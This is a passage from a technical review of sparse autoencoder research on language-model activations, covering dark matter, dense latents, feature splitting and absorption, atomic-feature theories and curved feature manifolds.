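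They also report that a linear probe predicts the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly, which they call "reassuring news for the linear representation hypothesis". In the simple case where features are perpendicular, the squared length of the activation is the sum of the features' squared strengths. If a feature always has strength *s* when active, its squared strength is *s* times its strength, which is linear. Adding these terms gives a single direction from which a probe can read the squared length.

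This is only mildly reassuring, because a concept stored on a circle can pass the same test if the circle's centre is displaced from the origin perpendicular to the circle's plane. Every point on the circle is then the same distance from the origin, and the direction of the centre shows whether the concept is present. Failing the test is also weak evidence against linearity. In the three-direction example, the squared length of the error is zero when one feature is active and positive when two are, and no linear probe predicts any of this variation.

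### Tests with known linear features

If the learned directions are wrong, a better encoder can't help much, because even the best strengths would multiply the wrong directions. That would fit the gradient pursuit result. Nobody knows the true directions in Gemma, so researchers have tested this on artificial data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations as sums of known features, with more features than dimensions. They gave the true feature directions to FISTA, a standard algorithm that searches for sparse feature strengths on each input. The strengths it recovered correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or better for between 50 and 10,000 features, so the problem was solvable.

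The autoencoders' learned directions had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.93 with the true ones, depending on the type of autoencoder. Running FISTA on these directions gave no meaningful improvement over the autoencoder's own encoder. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, but here the data are linear by construction.

The artificial autoencoders weren't much like the ones researchers use on language models, though. The artificial ones with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90% of their latents on an input, so they were hardly sparse. Replacing the autoencoder doesn't always improve training, either. An older method, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the directions, learned 100 features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, but at 5,000 features its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

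Where the older method worked, its performance suggests that the autoencoder's deficit in probing is a problem with the autoencoder and not with sparse dictionaries in general. For up to 500 features, a classifier built on the feature strengths it inferred reached 92% accuracy on new combinations of features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, it beat a TopK autoencoder on all eight text classification tasks, with a mean accuracy of 95.8% versus 94.6%. The linear probe scored 95.6%, so the gain over the probe was tiny.

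Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that training can move an autoencoder away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there. Their smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Two features were active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. They started an autoencoder at the true directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended to occur without the others, that component was negative.

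The reconstruction loss rewards this mixing. If a latent also represents part of another feature that usually occurs with its own, the autoencoder can reconstruct more with fewer active latents. A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average, and forced an L0 of 5. The true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary with mixed latents had an error of 2.73. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would discard the correct dictionary.

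Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is around 200, which is also where classifiers built on a few latents perform best. The evidence that low values are wrong is clearer than the evidence that 200 is exactly right. Engels and colleagues did much of their analysis with dictionaries whose L0 was about 60, so some of the dark matter they measured may come from dictionaries that were too sparse. That would fit their finding that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises, but the finding is weak support because allowing more active latents should reduce the error under almost any explanation.

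### Latents that fire all the time

An L0 that suits most features can still be too low for a few that are relevant on almost every token. Some latents in public dictionaries are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these dense latents were a by-product of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore respond to something already in the activations.

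Many of these latents come in pairs with almost opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some of these quantities have a clear use. One group of latents tracks how far the token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which a model needs at nearly every step. Another group affects how spread out the model's predictions are.

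A quantity that is present on a large share of tokens can fit the linear representation hypothesis, but it violates the assumption that features are rare. The autoencoder has to use an active latent to represent it on those tokens.

Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents that seemed to track whichever topics a passage was about, such as casino facts versus finding a buyer in one text and healthcare versus press conferences in another. When they steered the model along such a direction, a language model judging the output could usually match it to the topics of that passage. It called the match unclear 2–5% of the time when given examples from the same passage, but 53–80% of the time when given examples from other passages. These directions may work as registers whose content changes with the text. They would still be linear, but a list giving each direction one fixed meaning would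 describe them wrongly.

A single direction can also distort the measurement of dark matter. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, in some models, a few enormous values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary could then explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this cut the error on the rest of the activation by up to 33.9% at the same sparsity. The share of the 50 most important latents that had a match in a second training run also rose, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The activations hadn't changed, so the extra error had come from using a sparse dictionary to reconstruct a component that isn't sparse.

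### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, with their autoencoder reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, Gurnee also moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. If autoencoders made only harmless approximations, their errors should do no more damage than random ones of the same size. The reconstructions changed the predictions much more. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the result seemed to make dark matter more worrying.

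The comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others, so a step in a uniformly random direction goes mostly where the model is unlikely to respond much. For a more realistic comparison, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generated pairs of random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and stepped in the direction of the difference between the two vectors. They also tried the difference between two real activations. If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, so is that difference.

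The damage from reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormal on average under either comparison. At layer 6, it was nearly the same as the damage from the realistic random steps. The two differed more at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain this variation.

A second experiment on the same model supports this. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved one activation towards another in small steps and recorded where the model's response changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, at 41.5 when it was the reconstruction of a real activation, and at 52.5 when it was random. The reconstructions behaved almost like real activations, but the slight delay suggests they had lost some information.

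Reconstruction errors therefore do about as much damage as other errors of the same size along directions the model uses. The damage is still a reason to care about dark matter, which contains things the model relies on. But we would expect the same damage if the missing parts were ordinary linear features, so Gurnee's result gives no reason to think the network stores them in some other way.

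## Feature splitting and curved features

As a dictionary gets wider, its latents also undergo feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that the strings it fired on decoded to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent at a width of 1 million, two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

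Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a less precise version of that set. If so, features should eventually stop splitting as dictionaries grow.

A related problem, absorption, appears within a single dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that track the first letter of a word. One latent fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction overlapped slightly with the direction that a linear probe had learned for S. The overlap was about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Switching it off badly damaged the model's ability to name the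 first letter, while switching off only the part perpendicular to the probe's direction did almost nothing. The "short" latent had absorbed the S feature, so anyone using the main latent to detect words beginning with S would have missed "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that even autoencoders of the same width, trained on the same data, learn different latents when only the random initialization changes. Some of this difference comes from the training setup, since Delisle and Tan found far more matching latents between runs after removing a single dominant direction from the activations.

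All of this seems to count against the idea that a network has one true list of features, but how strongly depends on what causes the splitting. The sparsity penalty alone might cause it, wider dictionaries might be learning features further down a fixed list, or the feature might be a curve that the latents cover piece by piece.

### What the penalty rewards

Suppose a network represents a dog as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "animal" and one for "dog". If a dictionary has a separate latent for each vector, both latents activate at strength 1, and the L1 penalty is 2. A single unit-length latent pointing along the sum reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

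The saving is the same as for the coloured shapes, but merging needs no extra latents here because every dog is an animal. In absorption, the "dog" latent comes to include the animal direction, and the "animal" latent stops firing on dogs. If every kind of animal gets its own merged latent, the "animal" latent no longer fires at all and has split into these narrower latents.

Chanin and colleagues produced this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder merged them in this way but still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

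Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the general rule for dictionaries that minimise reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, with no encoder to limit them. In such a dictionary, no latent fires only when another does, unless the two have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both satisfy the rule by turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. In absorption, one of these categories is "animals that have no latent of their own".

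Dorrell also checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Every pair satisfied the condition that implies the rule on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs violated it on code and on French and German Wikipedia, so the rule describes how a dictionary fits its training data.

By the same reasoning, splitting has no natural end. If an activation uses two latents, a single new latent in the activation's direction can reconstruct it with less total strength, because the sum of two vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than their combined lengths. With enough latents, the optimal autoencoder has a separate latent for each distinct direction in the data, even if the network's features are all fixed directions.

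This may also explain a result in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), which compared the latents active on a noun before and after adding up to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents added up, the shovel latents should stay on and the yellow ones should join them. Wide enough autoencoders behaved this way on artificial data. On real phrases, the changes in active latents poorly matched people's sense of how much the concept had changed. Merged latents would cause this mismatch, because a latent for yellow shovels replaces the latent for shovels. But the network's own representation of the noun may also change with its context.

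### A fixed list that wider dictionaries recover

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a fixed list. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* out of *M* feature directions, with non-negative strengths, and that no combination of 2*K* or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. They then prove that the list is unique in the following sense:

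- No dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly can manage with fewer than *K* active latents.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than *M* latents must use at least 2*K* of them on some input.
- An exact dictionary with the same *M* and *K* must be the same dictionary.

The proof requires every set of *K* features to occur together in a wide enough range of proportions. A hierarchy violates this because "dog" never occurs without "animal". The theorem also permits other dictionaries with more than *M* latents, and it covers only exact reconstruction, which no trained autoencoder achieves.

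Another theorem shows that an approximate dictionary smaller than the true list of features recovers the most common features first, if it is close to optimal and has the right number of active latents. A feature is guaranteed to appear at width *m* if it is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the *m*-th combined. This guarantee is weak: if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the width. In simulations, the autoencoders recovered many more. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for hierarchies of features, showing that a large enough dictionary has one latent that fires whenever the parent is present and others that fire for each child.

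That seems to contradict Dorrell, but the two theories impose sparsity differently. Under an L1 penalty, merging "animal" with "dog" always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead allow a fixed number of active latents, as TopK autoencoders do. Merging then helps only when that number is too small for all the features present, because it frees a place for another latent.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions with TopK autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that search tools can compare passages.

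1. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. At a width of 4,096, about 70% had a match in all five larger dictionaries, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents. Between 26% and 59% matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
3. Large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the best single latent for each category did best, on average, at the two largest widths.

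The third prediction implies that a parent latent lost to splitting should reappear. Peng and colleagues found an example, the latent for inputs that begin with the letter *a*. The table shows the share of inputs on which it fired.

| Width | Begins with "ab" | Begins with "ap" | Begins with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

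They explain this by the number of latents available to a family of features. With one latent for pets, dogs and cats, the best choice is a general pet latent. With two, the best choice is one latent that merges the pet and dog features and another that merges the pet and cat features, so no single latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent each feature separately.

But the smaller dictionaries also had fewer active latents, with 32 at the smallest widths and 128 at the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave every dictionary 128, the dip disappeared. The splitting in this example therefore came mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, which supports the sparsity explanation as much as the fixed-list one.

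The 70% figure is well above chance, since random directions in these models are almost perpendicular, but it is weaker evidence that the matched latents are pure features. A merged latent for "animal" plus "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the pure "animal" direction, which is just enough to count as a match. Matches across datasets may also come partly from the text itself, since Heap and colleagues showed that even random networks can preserve the sparse structure of their inputs. Nobody yet knows whether the results hold for the activations inside a model that predicts text, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test.

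### Latents along a curve

Some features may not break down into a fixed list of parts that a sparse autoencoder could recover. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. A concept represented along a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more curves in Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for years, temperatures and colours. The curves seem to affect the model's answers. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

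They then trained five types of autoencoder (L1, JumpReLU, TopK and two variants of TopK) on one layer and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. An autoencoder could capture a curve compactly if the same few latents spanned the space containing it and reconstructed every point. On average, the autoencoders needed many more latents than the curve had dimensions. Different latents covered different stretches of the curve, with a good deal of overlap. On the curve representing years, some latents tracked the decade and others fired on years with the same final digit.

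A circle of radius one shows why latents might cover a curve this way. Suppose a dictionary has *n* latents pointing at evenly spaced places on the circle, and only one may be active. The worst-placed point lies halfway between two latents, at an angle of π/*n* from each. The best available strength is cos(π/*n*), which leaves an error of length

$$\sin(\pi/n)$$

With 7 latents the worst error is 0.43, and with 50 it is 0.06. Every increase in the number of latents lowers the error, so splitting can continue indefinitely. If the network stored only seven exact points, one for each day, splitting would end at seven latents.

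This result depends largely on the limit of one active latent. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly with at most two active. Their activations have an average L1 norm of 4/π, or about 1.27, compared with 1 when a latent points straight at each point. An L1 penalty therefore favours many narrow latents over a compact, exact description. In artificial data built from known curves, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders captured curves compactly when about four latents were active, and did worse with fewer or more. So even when a feature is curved, how finely it splits depends partly on how the autoencoder is trained.

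Curved features complicate the first prediction of the fixed-list theory. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with 7 latents and a large one covers it with 50 evenly spaced latents. Each of the 7 lies within 3.6 degrees of one of the 50, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.998. All 7 would count as persistent features, although the circle has no fixed list of directions.

A better test is whether related latents become more similar or less similar as the dictionary widens. On the circle, the similarity between neighbours rises from 0.62 with 7 latents to 0.99 with 50. If wider dictionaries instead separate merged latents into pure features, the similarity should fall. Peng and colleagues measured this for latents that respond to first letters or prefixes beginning with *a*, and the median fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. That favours a fixed list for prefixes,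 which have no obvious reason to form a curve. The same measurement for dates or temperatures would be more informative.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also explain why different random starts give different latents, because many sets of directions cover a curve equally well. A circle alone can't explain much of this, because if two dictionaries each cover it with seven evenly spaced latents, every latent in one lies within 26 degrees of a latent in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But in four dimensions, two equally good sets of perpendicular axes can have no pair more similar than 0.5. Both sets span the same space, so the choice of directions within it is arbitrary. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report a result of this kind in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Their latents respond to squares and products of the numbers in an activation,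 and autoencoders built on different assumptions about shape recovered the same subspace from different dictionary entries.

### Whether curves count against linearity

The definition of linearity in Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic allows features with several dimensions, but its scaling requirement restricts their shape. Each point on a curve must define a ray from a common zero point, and moving along that ray may change only the feature's strength. A change of meaning, such as from Tuesday to Wednesday, must correspond to a change of angle. A circle of days centred on the zero point meets the requirement, because Tuesday can be weak or strong without becoming another day.

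Each ray then behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, which is why probes and steering still work. But there are infinitely many rays, none of them special. Olah suggested that continuity would be a reason to treat the circle as a single feature. If the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, seven separate day features describe the representation badly.

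Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, place curves outside the linear representation hypothesis, which they define as the claim that each concept is a single direction with a strength. They add that distances along a curve carry meaning, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about directions. But they model activations as sums of points, one from each of a few curves, which keeps the addition that Olah considers fundamental. Peng and colleagues go further and argue that curves need no new kind of feature, since ordinary features whose strengths vary together can trace one out. For example, strengths of cos θ and sin θ (or their negatives) along two axes trace out a circle.

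Much of this disagreement is over the definition, but experiments could settle whether these features scale, since a point on a fixed curve need not have weaker and stronger versions. One test would be to lengthen the Wednesday part of an activation. On Olah's account, the model should treat the result as more strongly Wednesday and never as another day. Moving activations from Wednesday to Thursday doesn't test scaling. Until Olah's prediction fails, curves count against the assumption that features are one-dimensional, but not against linear format.

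Csordás and colleagues published a more serious counterexample in 2024, more serious because giving features extra dimensions doesn't resolve it. They studied a copying task in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. The smallest networks marked a token's position by the size of its vector instead of by a direction.

In a simplified version, tokens A and B have perpendicular directions, and the network adds the first token at full length and the second at a tenth of that. The four possible sequences then lie on a straight line in the order BB, BA, AB, AA. The second token alternates along this line (B, A, B, A), so no linear probe can read it. The activation is still a sum of vectors, but scaling a vector can change what it represents, since making the second token's vector ten times longer turns it into a first token's vector.

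Larger networks trained on the same task did learn linear representations, so the result refutes the claim that networks always represent things linearly, but it doesn't show that language models do otherwise. A sparse autoencoder trained on the small networks could reconstruct these activations perfectly with one latent for A and one for B, yet anyone who took a strength of 0.1 to mean that A was only weakly present would be wrong about what the network had stored.
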